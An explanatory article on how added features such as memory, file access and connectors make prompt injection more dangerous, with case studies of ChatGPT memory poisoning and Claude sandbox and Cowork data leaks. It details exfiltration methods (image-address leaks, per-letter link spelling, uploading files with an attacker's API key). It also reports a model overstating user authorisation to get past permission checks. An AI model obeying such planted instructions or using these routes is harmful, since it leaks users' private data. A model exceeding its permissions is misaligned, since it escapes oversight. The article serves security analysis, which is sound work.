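# Assessing new AI features that make known, unfixed model flaws more dangerous

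## What does it mean for a new feature to make a known flaw worse?

AI developers release models with weaknesses they know about, either because no fix exists or because the weakness seemed minor. Such a weakness is a *tolerated flaw*. For example, a model may state false things with confidence, or follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a browser extension despite warning users in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that malicious instructions hidden in web content are the biggest risk facing AI tools of this kind.

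A *feature* is anything a developer adds around a model that changes what it can read, remember, reach or do, such as web browsing, memory or access to files. A new feature can turn a tolerated flaw from a nuisance into a serious harm without changing the flaw itself, because the same mistake now has worse consequences.

### One mistake in four versions

Suppose an assistant only summarises web pages, and a user gives it a page comparing heat pumps. The page's author has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the reader's latest invoices, send them to a certain address, and do the same in every later conversation. The user cannot see this text, but the model receives it with the rest of the page and tries to comply.

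In the first version, the assistant cannot search a mailbox or send anything, and it has no memory. The result is a bad summary, perhaps one that leaves out the heat pumps and includes an apology for finding no invoices. The user ignores it and reads the page herself.

Then the developer lets the assistant read her email. The page is the same and so is the mistake, but now the assistant searches her mailbox and prints three invoices in the middle of the summary. This is odd and unpleasant. Still, only she sees it, provided the chat window offers no *egress*, meaning any route by which data can leave the system. (Such a route can be hard to spot: a window that loads pictures from the web can carry data out inside a picture's address.)

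In the third version, the assistant can also send messages, and it sends the invoices to the attacker within seconds. She may find the message in her sent folder, but she cannot recall it.

The fourth version adds memory. The assistant stores the last part of the hidden line as if it were one of the user's standing preferences. A week later she asks for a soup recipe, with no web page involved, and the assistant sends off that week's invoices before answering. Taking down the original page would not stop the leak, which continues until someone reads through the assistant's memory and recognises that the entry came from the hidden line.

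The flaw throughout is *prompt injection*, in which a model goes against its user's wishes by following instructions that someone placed in content it processes. The later versions of the assistant are also *agents*, models that use tools and take several steps towards a goal.

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022. His *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) makes much the same argument by comparing a translation program with an email assistant. In the translation program, a stray instruction made the model GPT-3 answer in eighteenth-century pirate English instead of French, which did no harm. The assistant, a prototype, could search its owner's email and send replies. An incoming message might tell it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to a stranger and then delete them, and by default nothing in the design would stop the assistant from doing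 so.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar progression in real browsers with a built-in agent. Injection alone let the security firm's researchers plant false information in the chat history. With a way to send data out of the browser, they could send that history to an attacker's server. Once the agent also had tools for fetching private data, they could also steal whatever data those tools reached.

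### Why prompt injection has no known complete fix

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the web page as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, says that inside the model there is no data or instruction, only the next token. Developers can label the untrusted text, which makes attacks harder, but the labels are themselves tokens in the same sequence.

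Older systems also mixed commands with data. In the 1960s, people could make free calls from American pay phones by blowing a 2,600-hertz whistle, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's security blog, recounts how AT&T could change the tones but could not stop the trick until it moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. The fix is a query whose structure the program sets before it receives the user's text.

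That fix does not work for prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a parser can tell code from data in SQL because SQL has a grammar, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers also want some of this behaviour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents often should adopt new instructions as they work. For instance, someone who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the program's setup guide.

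*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves this intuition. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "you" becomes the same vector whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. Suppose a judge sees only a vector and must decide whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. Even the best possible judge errs with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of trusted and untrusted vectors. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary, so the distributions overlap and the error stays above zero.

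The proof also shows that untrusted text enters the same calculation the model uses to decide whether to refuse a request or use a tool. Training cannot guarantee a fix, because it covers a finite number of phrasings while an attacker can disguise one request in endless ways. So no safeguard that works wholly inside such a model can guarantee that disguising a request will never change the decision. For the model's deeper layers, where context has already altered each vector, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. Their proof also does not cover designs that enforce separation from the start, such as a conventional program outside the model that decides which tools it may use.

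We can infer little about how often attacks work in practice from the lack of a guarantee against them, and models have quickly become better at resisting them. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for one of Anthropic's 2026 models, though 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true rate of a per cent or two. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on the same model succeeded 2 per cent of the time within fifteen attempts on a broader test, and still describes general prevention as impossible. More training does not always help, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, described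 research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The risk that remains after all the safeguards is called *residual risk*, and anyone who adds a feature to a model has to plan around it.

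### Other flaws that developers tolerate

Prompt injection is the best-documented tolerated flaw, but several others matter when a model gains new abilities.

*Invented facts*, which researchers usually call hallucinations, are false statements that a model presents as fact. Developers track them in *system cards*, which are published reports on the tests and safeguards for a model or product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

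*Excessive agreement*, or sycophancy, is a model's tendency to endorse or flatter the user's existing views when it should correct them. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, attributes both overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices. If so, developers have more control over these two flaws than over prompt injection, and Anthropic did report marked improvement on both hallucination and sycophancy in its Sonnet 5 model.

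*Exceeding the task* means taking actions that nobody asked for, often to finish an assigned job. The Anthropic card reports that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 got around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

*Trusting an unverified request* means acting on an instruction or a claim of authority that the model cannot check. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One of the prompt's routine setup steps copied the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic counts this as a direct form of prompt injection, but the instruction came from the legitimate user, so a filter that looks for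 text at odds with the user's wishes would have found nothing to flag.

### How a feature raises the risk

Engineers commonly treat risk as likelihood times consequence, and Anthropic does the same for its agents. Training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the *blast radius*, the most damage a failure could do with the system's access, keeps growing as the company gives its models more access. If the invented assistant falls for one poisoned page in a hundred, that rate is the same in all four versions, and only the consequence increases. David C proposes a strict way of measuring that consequence, as the worst that could happen if the attacker had the tools directly.

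The likelihood also depends on how the model is deployed. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the same model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. A feature can therefore raise either factor in the multiplication, and it does so in three ways.

Each new source of text gives an attacker another place to leave instructions. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts among the openings that browsing creates. A *connector*, a link that gives the model access to an outside service such as email or cloud storage, has the same effect even when the connector is sound. Anthropic describes a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that passes every malware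 check and then loads a poisoned instruction file into the model's input. The model can therefore encounter more attacks, even if each one is no more likely to succeed.

**A new feature can give a model access to more data or let it take more actions**, as when the invented assistant gained the mailbox and then the power to send. In a test by OpenAI, an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the browser agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. Developers can also limit this access and these actions. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment, limits what code run by a model can touch, and an agent that can only read a database is much safer to deploy widely than one that can write to it.

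A new feature can make a known flaw worse by making its effects last longer. In a plain chat, the effects of a bad answer normally end with the chat. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, classifies attacks partly by where their effects persist: an injected prompt lasts for the session, misuse of a tool can leave traces in the workspace, and a poisoned entry stays in the agent's memory. Anthropic warns that an injection in notes or files that an agent loads at startup comes back every time the agent starts. The effects can also appear long after the injection, so a user who notices something wrong may find no suspicious page in the agent's recent activity.

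One feature often does several of these things at once. An email connector gives the model access to the owner's emails and lets any stranger send it text. Abilities from different features also combine, so a common test for data-theft risk checks whether one system has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, all because of the same underlying flaw. The targets ranged from a browser extension to stored memory.

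### Two problems that look similar

A new feature can also introduce a bug of its own. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers told Anthropic about three weaknesses in Claude Code that let a downloaded project trigger actions before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, the program ran a command from the project's settings file while starting up, and the model played no part. Anthropic fixed the weaknesses by making the program wait for the user's consent.

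One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine replacing the model with one that never makes the mistake. The startup bug would remain, but the invoices would no longer leak. An engineer who inspects only the invented assistant's mail tool or its memory won't find the problem, because each works as designed and the harm comes from how they interact with the model's flaw.

A more capable model may also do more damage with the same tools. Anthropic observes that stronger models make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of the model's capabilities. The Anthropic system card says that risks change both as models grow more capable and as developers deploy them in new settings. Companies often launch a new model and new features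 close together, which makes their effects hard to separate afterwards. Holding the model fixed and changing only the feature, as in the heat-pump example, isolates the feature's effect.

### Why "minor" depends on the date

When a developer rates a flaw as minor, that rating depends on both the mistake itself and everything the model could do at the time. Willison was right that a translator that talks like a pirate does little harm, as long as, in the condition he stated, the program shows its output only to the person who sent it the text. If the program is given access to a mailbox, that condition no longer holds, even though the flaw is unchanged and no one has reassessed it. A *launch review*, the set of checks and decisions that a developer makes before a release, can easily miss this if it covers only what is new.

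The conditions behind a rating can change quickly. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that this access is now routine. Part of the reason is that the models fail less often, so a rating can also become too harsh over time. But if a flaw was rated "minor" before Claude had that access, the rating isn't evidence that the flaw is still minor in a system that has it.

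The company ran into a small case of this after the exercise with the stolen credentials. Staff posted the working prompt in the internal chat to discuss it. Then someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the team added a marker string to the thread to detect if an agent picked the prompt up.

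## What happened when ChatGPT gained memory while it could still leak data?

In 2024, ChatGPT had a problem much like that of the fourth version of the invented assistant, which stored a stranger's instruction and acted on it a week later. OpenAI added long-term memory to ChatGPT when injected text could already make it send data out. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had reported that leak ten months before the first users received memory. He later showed what an attacker could do with the leak and memory together.

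### The image leak and the link check

To include a picture in an answer, ChatGPT writes the picture's web address into its reply, and the user's app fetches the picture without asking. A web address can also contain data, and the server that receives the request normally logs it. Injected text could therefore make ChatGPT write the address of a picture on an attacker's server, with part of the conversation added at the end. After the app fetched the picture, the attacker could read that part of the conversation in the log. Willison (2023) noted that an attacker could also have the model encode the data first.

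Rehberger told OpenAI about this in early April 2023. In December he could still demonstrate it live on a volunteer's conversation. The next day he noticed that OpenAI had added a check, which he described in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Before displaying a picture, the web app sent the picture's address to an OpenAI service named url_safe. If the service flagged the address as unsafe, the app did not fetch the picture, so the data did not leak.

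The check worked only in the web app, so the iPhone app was as exposed as before. The check also approved some addresses on Rehberger's own server. He tried 36, one for each letter and digit, and nine got through, enough to send out the word "hi" in two requests. This was slow and easier to notice than the original leak. He suggested running the check on OpenAI's servers, where it would protect every app, and limiting the number of pictures in a reply. He also wrote that the risk had grown with each new feature, including plugins, browsing and the code interpreter.

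### Memory arrives

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of its free and paying users. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. The post discusses bias and the storing of sensitive information, such as health details, but does not mention text planted by a third party. A day later, Willison (2024) explained that the model had a new tool called *bio*, and that anything it wrote with the tool would appear in its input in future conversations.

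VentureBeat reported that OpenAI extended memory that spring to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers outside Europe and South Korea. By May, Rehberger had tested whether outside content could also trigger the memory tool, and Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes three ways it could. When he referred to a Google document in a chat, ChatGPT turned each of the document's bullet points into a memory. An uploaded image also worked. Web pages were harder because ChatGPT at first refused to use the memory tool after browsing, but he got past the refusal a few times. One method was a page that asked for a picture and a new memory together. Injected text could also delete all of the user's stored memories.

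OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that strangers could now alter a user's profile and, through it, every future conversation. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, he showed a planted memory that stopped ChatGPT from working in any chat until the user found and deleted the memory.

### Rehberger's full demonstration

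In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined a planted memory with the old image leak. It used the ChatGPT app for macOS, which OpenAI had released that year without an effective link check. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows how the data moved:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page, and the page's text enters the conversation along with the attacker's hidden instructions.
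2. ChatGPT calls its memory tool and stores an instruction to send out future messages, as if the user had asked for this.
3. The user starts a new chat on another subject. The stored instruction is part of the model's input from the beginning.
4. The user types a message. ChatGPT replies and adds an invisible picture, whose address contains the message and the reply.
5. The app fetches the picture, and the attacker's server records the address.

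The last two steps repeat with every message, and all of the last three with every new chat.

The image leak used to end with the conversation in which the user had opened the page. Once ChatGPT had memory, one visit exposed everything the user typed afterwards, and the main warning was a small "Memory updated" notice in the first chat. Rehberger added that an attacker could in principle use the same connection to send ChatGPT new instructions, changing the attack after planting it. His post describes a proof of concept and reports no real victims.

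OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, with version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on 20 September. The fix stopped the app from sending messages out through images, but a web page or document could still write arbitrary content into memory. Embrace The Red advised users to review their stored memories regularly.

### The combination returns in 2025

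In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations as well as on saved memories. Rehberger found that the model's input included material from recent conversations, where injected text could access it. He published an attack in August 2025, a month in which he released one report a day (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). A planted memory had exposed what the user typed after the attack. The chat-history feature also exposed what the user had typed before it, without the attacker having to plant anything lasting.

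The link check was meant to prevent this, but it approved addresses on a Microsoft cloud-storage domain where anyone can open an account and read the server logs. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* says Rehberger reported this gap and several others in October 2024. He asked OpenAI about them repeatedly in the month before he published but received no update.

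Tenable, a security company, had found another gap. The check always approved addresses on bing.com, and Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the sites they list, so any site in Bing's index could be reached through an approved address. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) records that the company reported this on 10 December 2024 and asked for updates six times by early March. OpenAI had not fixed it when Tenable published.

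By November 2025, Tenable had used this gap to build an attack that exploited ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI was by then using a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, to open web pages for ChatGPT. SearchGPT could not see the user's memories or chats, so hijacking it should have gained an attacker nothing, but ChatGPT reads SearchGPT's answers as part of the conversation. In Tenable's *HackedGPT*, a malicious page made SearchGPT put instructions into its answer. ChatGPT followed them and stored a memory that made it leak private information with every later response. Bing's links are fixed, so nobody can add data to them. Tenable instead had Bing index one page for each letter, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by loading the matching pages in order.

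Tenable showed the memory attack on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of its seven findings also held for GPT-5. OpenAI worked with Tenable to fix some of them.

OpenAI tried to keep dangerous features apart. It launched its ChatGPT agent with memory switched off and added two rules to ordinary ChatGPT. According to *ZombieAgent*, by Radware, another security company, a chat could no longer use memory once it had used a connector, and ChatGPT could not open an attacker's web address that it had found in memory. Radware got around both rules by using a shared file to plant a memory that made ChatGPT read a certain email from the attacker before it answered anything. This avoided the first rule because a chat could still use memory before a connector, and the second because the web addresses were in the email, not in memory. The email again had one address per character, because OpenAI had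 by then stopped ChatGPT from adding data to an address.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates the public report to 8 January 2026. Radware had also tampered with a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. Blocking every route for leaking data would not prevent that kind of damage, since no data has to leave ChatGPT.

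### Memory poisoning in 2026

By early 2026, ordinary companies were trying to plant memories in AI assistants as a form of marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Such links exist for ChatGPT and other assistants. It is unknown how many attempts created a memory, but Microsoft notes that success varied between assistants and changed over time.

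Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often this kind of attack works. They used an automated search to find wording that could plant almost any false memory, then hid it in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 per cent of 500 false memories about the user's preferences and similar matters, and 91.5 per cent of 200 meant to influence an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2 and 6.5 per cent respectively. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, so part of the difference came from the product around the model. They also tried 25 attacks in the live ChatGPT interface, with GPT-5.4, and 24 worked. All 25 had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the live figure does not estimate how often a new attack would work.

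A stored memory does harm only if the assistant later uses it. In one test, a separate program chose which memories to show GPT-5.5. It picked the planted memory 96 per cent of the time when the new task was on a related subject, and 13 per cent of the time otherwise. When the planted memory reached the model in a related task, the agent acted on it in 79 per cent of cases. The researchers describe ChatGPT's design as simpler, with every saved memory placed in the model's input, so a planted memory would reach the model without having to be selected.

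Defences helped, but unevenly. Optimised instructions not to form memories from outside content cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored preferences to 1.2 per cent, but when the researchers adapted an attack to those instructions, the rate rose to 15.2 per cent.

*Bad Memory* (2026) tested agents that keep their memory in files and found that a model could refuse a malicious instruction but still leave it in the file, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. Connected apps create a similar but shorter-lived problem in ChatGPT. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) shows that one app can plant text in the context that all of a session's apps share, and that this text then takes effect through a different, harmless app on a later turn.

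OpenAI began rolling out a redesigned memory for ChatGPT on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process now builds the memory from many conversations, and that users can read and correct a summary of it. The post reports tests of whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps its information up to date, but no tests with planted text.

The redesign could make poisoning harder or easier. When Pulipaka and colleagues let a separate memory manager decide what to store, the rate for GPT-5.5 fell from 99.8 to 75 per cent, although that manager was not OpenAI's. But they also point out that such a process runs after the malicious text has entered the conversation, too late for a real-time defence. The redesign may also remove the point at which a notice could alert users to a new memory.

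### What is fixed as of December 2026

OpenAI has closed many of the specific ways data could leak. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) sets out a stricter rule for links, under which ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already seen that exact address in public. The crawler would normally not have seen an address with someone's private data added to it, so ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. OpenAI preferred this rule to a list of trusted sites partly because trusted sites can redirect to other sites, as Bing did. The post does not discuss the letter-by-letter method, which could use only addresses that are already public and leak data through the order in which ChatGPT requests them.

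Besides links, data could also leak through the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections but still looked up domain names, and a lookup can carry small pieces of data. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes this leak, which OpenAI had also found internally and fixed on 20 February 2026. In June OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outgoing requests. Check Point then found a way around it through the feature that previews web pages inside a chat, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI fixed this second flaw on 18 September.

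Researchers could still plant false memories in the live version of ChatGPT in spring 2026, and OpenAI's published evaluations of the new memory do not show whether this is still possible.

### What a reviewer could have known on launch day

The separate pieces of the problem were public by 13 February 2024. Prompt injection had been named in 2022, and Rehberger had written in December that the link check did not cover the iPhone app and let some characters through even on the web. OpenAI also knew, before anyone outside did, that stored notes would enter every later conversation. A reviewer with these facts could have asked whether a document can write a memory and whether a memory can make ChatGPT load a picture. To answer the first question harmlessly, a tester could have given ChatGPT a document that asks it to remember that the user likes ice cream, then looked at the list of memories.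 Rehberger's tests in May were not much more elaborate.

Other things were harder to foresee, since nobody had yet shown publicly that outside text could trigger ChatGPT's memory tool, and the macOS app did not exist. Starting with a small share of users was a sensible way to limit the damage from surprises. The launch post doesn't mention planted text, but it is only an announcement, so the omission does not prove that OpenAI's internal review overlooked the risk.

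OpenAI's actions later in the year are harder to excuse. When it made memory available to free accounts on 5 September 2024, it had known for months that outside text could write memories, and it had received Rehberger's full demonstration in June, so it didn't need to predict the risk. The company fixed the macOS leak in September but continued to classify the planted memories as a "Model Safety Issue". That label is easier to defend for a memory that can only distort ChatGPT's answers than for one that can make ChatGPT send the user's messages to a stranger.

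## What happened when Claude gained file access while a known leak was open?

Claude had a similar leak, but the feature that made it worse was file access, not memory. In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind the ChatGPT demonstrations, told Anthropic that injected text could make Claude send private data to an attacker through Anthropic's own service. Eleven weeks later the company launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works on the files in a folder on the user's computer, and the same attack worked there.

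### A sandbox with a short list of permitted sites

On 9 September 2025, Anthropic gave Claude a sandbox on the company's servers where it could write and run programs. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) presented this as a way to get finished spreadsheets, slides and PDFs from a chat. At the end, Anthropic warned that the feature gave Claude internet access, which "may put your data at risk", and told users to monitor their chats closely.

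Claude used the connection to install extra software, among other things. Anthropic limited the connection with an *allowlist*, a list of the only sites a system may contact. Willison (2025) tried the sandbox on launch day and reported in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter* that Claude's programs could install a Python package but could not open ordinary web pages, including Google's. The published list held GitHub, the main Python and JavaScript package libraries, and two of Anthropic's own addresses. ChatGPT's sandbox had no such internet access, which Willison thought limited the damage an attacker could do.

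Anthropic's help page warned that hidden instructions in a file or on a website could trick Claude into reading private data from a connected service and then using the sandbox to send that data to someone else. Willison found it interesting that Anthropic still gave this warning after blocking so much of the internet. His best guess was that the company knew how many ways there are to send data out through GitHub.

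### The leak through Anthropic's own address

Rehberger read the same list and focused on the first entry, the address of Anthropic's API, which other people's programs use to access Claude. Each request to the API carries a key, a long password that identifies the account making the request. The sandbox checked that a request was going to a permitted address, but not whose key it carried.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* shows how an attacker could use this. A user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude gathers some private data, saves it as a file in the sandbox and uploads the file to the API with that key. The API treats this as an ordinary customer upload and stores the file in the attacker's account. Each file could be up to 30 megabytes, and an attacker could take several, whereas the ChatGPT leak had to fit its data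 into the web addresses of images.

In the demonstration, the attacker stole the user's most recent conversation. Claude could look it up because Anthropic had recently let it search past chats, so here too one new feature increased the amount of data an attacker could steal through another.

Rehberger's attack worked on his first attempt, but Claude then refused his instructions for some time, partly because a key in plain view looked suspicious. He eventually found a version that worked. He gave no success rate, so his demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often a real attacker would have succeeded.

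Rehberger reported the leak on 25 October 2025, four days after Anthropic had made the feature generally available on its paid plans. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered the problem a model safety issue, nearly the same label OpenAI had used for planted memories. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that leaks of this kind were in scope and that it had closed the report because of a fault in its process.

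The label matters because it points to a remedy. If the problem is that Claude obeys a stranger, the remedy is better training, which will never be complete, whereas an engineer can fix a sandbox that uploads files to anybody's account. Rehberger saw the sandbox as the problem and proposed that it let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. He also thought the name of the default setting, "Package managers only", could lead people to assume it was safe.

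### Cowork launches with the leak still open

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it was at first available only to Mac users who subscribed to Max, one of the company's more expensive plans. Cowork applied the methods of Claude Code to office work. A user could choose a folder and ask Claude to sort, summarise or rewrite the files in it.

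Anthropic worked hard to contain this agent. Claude ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system inside the user's real one. Anthropic writes that the machine could access only the chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder on the disk, and that the user's login credentials stayed outside it. The virtual machine had an allowlist too, and Anthropic's API was on it because Cowork cannot function without calling Claude.

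Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrates the leak in the new product. In the demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file found online. The file poses as a *skill*, a set of reusable instructions for Claude, and contains text too small and pale to see. When the user asks for an analysis of the folder, Claude uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's account, and the attacker can then ask Claude questions about it. The estimate contains financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

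PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, for this attack. The larger Opus 4.5 resists injection better, but it also leaked a file of customer records in a separate test, in which the user uploaded a malicious guide while building a software tool. These are single successes, so they don't show how often such attacks work, and neither PromptArmor nor Rehberger reported a real victim.

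Anthropic lists the Cowork leak among the risks it missed. That is fair for the original allowlist, since a company checking a list for dangerous addresses can easily overlook its own. It is less convincing for the Cowork launch, because by then Anthropic had held Rehberger's report for eleven weeks and had accepted for ten that such leaks counted as security problems. A tester could have repeated his attack in Cowork with a harmless file before the launch, but it is not public whether anyone did.

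The restricted preview limited the number of people exposed, but only briefly. Anthropic extended Cowork to the cheaper Pro plan on 16 January, two days after PromptArmor published. Anthropic has not said when it fixed the leak, so it may or may not still have been open when these new users gained access.

### What Cowork changed

Both products had the same flaw and the same leak, so the difference in risk came from how else they differed. The biggest change was in the data Claude could reach. In a chat, Claude could leak only what the conversation gave it access to, such as uploaded files, a project, past chats or a connected service. Cowork added whole folders from the user's own disk. Someone who chose a folder because they needed a few files from it also exposed everything else in it, including files they had forgotten about. In Cowork, a hijacked Claude could also damage the original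 files, whereas in a chat it worked in a temporary sandbox with no access to the user's disk.

Anthropic built Cowork for people who do not program, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reports that more than 90 per cent of its use was not software development. Plenty of people who use a chatbot to make spreadsheets don't program either, so the two groups differed less than one might expect. Cowork's users differed more from those of Claude Code, whose typical user can read a command and has some idea of what it will do.

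Claude Code originally asked its users before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reasoned that an office worker could not be expected to judge such commands, so Cowork needed a fixed boundary that was always on. This is sensible, but if the boundary has a hole, nobody is asked to approve what gets through. PromptArmor stresses that its attack needed no human approval at any point. Anthropic also relied on users in a chat to watch Claude and stop it if something looked wrong.

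Watching Claude work would not have helped the user much. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user could see that Claude was running a command but had to expand that line to see the details. Even then, the user would have had to recognise that an upload to Anthropic, the product's maker, was a theft.

Anthropic's warnings became more general as the data at risk grew. The help page for the chat sandbox had named the kind of data at risk and how it could leak. At the Cowork launch, as PromptArmor quotes it, Anthropic warned of "unique risks" from the agent's independence and internet access, and advised users to watch for suspicious actions and keep sensitive files away from Cowork. PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops. Willison objected in both cases to leaving the monitoring to users, though in September he added that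 he was not sure what more Anthropic could do.

For the leak itself, at least, there was something more to do.

### How Anthropic closed the leak in Cowork

Anthropic kept its API on Cowork's allowlist, but a *proxy*, a program that network traffic must pass through, now checks every request to the API. It allows only requests that carry the Cowork session's own token, a temporary credential that Anthropic issues to the virtual machine. If injected text supplies an attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request before any file leaves the machine. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender.

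Even when the injection succeeds and Claude tries to upload the file as the hidden text instructs, the upload fails. This repair is close to what Rehberger had proposed in October.

The check has to happen inside the virtual machine, because that is the only place where the request can be traced to this user's session. On Anthropic's servers, an upload from Cowork with the attacker's key looks exactly like the attacker uploading a file from home.

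Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now describes it as "a capability grant", because allowing a site also allows everything anyone can do there. Allowing the API so that Cowork could call Claude had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The gaps in OpenAI's link check, which trusted Bing and a Microsoft storage domain, had the same cause.

To apply this lesson, a reviewer has to check what each site on an allowlist can do, including whether strangers can hold accounts there, whether it stores what people send it, and whether it passes requests on to other sites. At least the first two are true of GitHub, the entry that worried Willison. Rehberger also thought other permitted sites might allow similar attacks.

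The repair covers only part of the problem. Claude can still follow hidden instructions in Cowork and damage files in the chosen folder, and any connector the user adds may give data another way to leak. Anthropic describes the new proxy only as part of Cowork's virtual machine, not the chat sandbox where Rehberger found the leak.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude* still listed the API on the chat sandbox's allowlist. This does not prove that the leak is open there, because Cowork also still permits the address but checks the credential. Anthropic may have added the same check to the chat sandbox without announcing it. The page lists other safeguards, including a program that tries to detect injected instructions and stop Claude, but does not mention a credential check.

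The sandbox launched as an experimental setting on paid plans, but it is now on by default for everyone, including free users. Individual accounts also have network access by default, and the allowlist has grown to include package sites for the programming language Rust and the operating system Ubuntu. Turning network access off closes this route, though Anthropic notes that connectors can still carry data out.

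The two products are also merging. In July 2026 Anthropic began offering a version of Cowork that runs on Anthropic's servers, with each session in a separate temporary environment that cannot reach the user's network. In September it began making everything Cowork does available in any conversation with Claude. A weakness reported in one product is therefore increasingly likely to matter in the other.

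### Dispatch and the logged-in web page

On 17 March 2026 Anthropic added Dispatch to Cowork. Dispatch lets people send a task from their phone to Claude Desktop, the Claude program on their computer, and come back later for the result. On 23 March Anthropic let Claude operate the computer's other programs by pointing and clicking, including for tasks sent through Dispatch.

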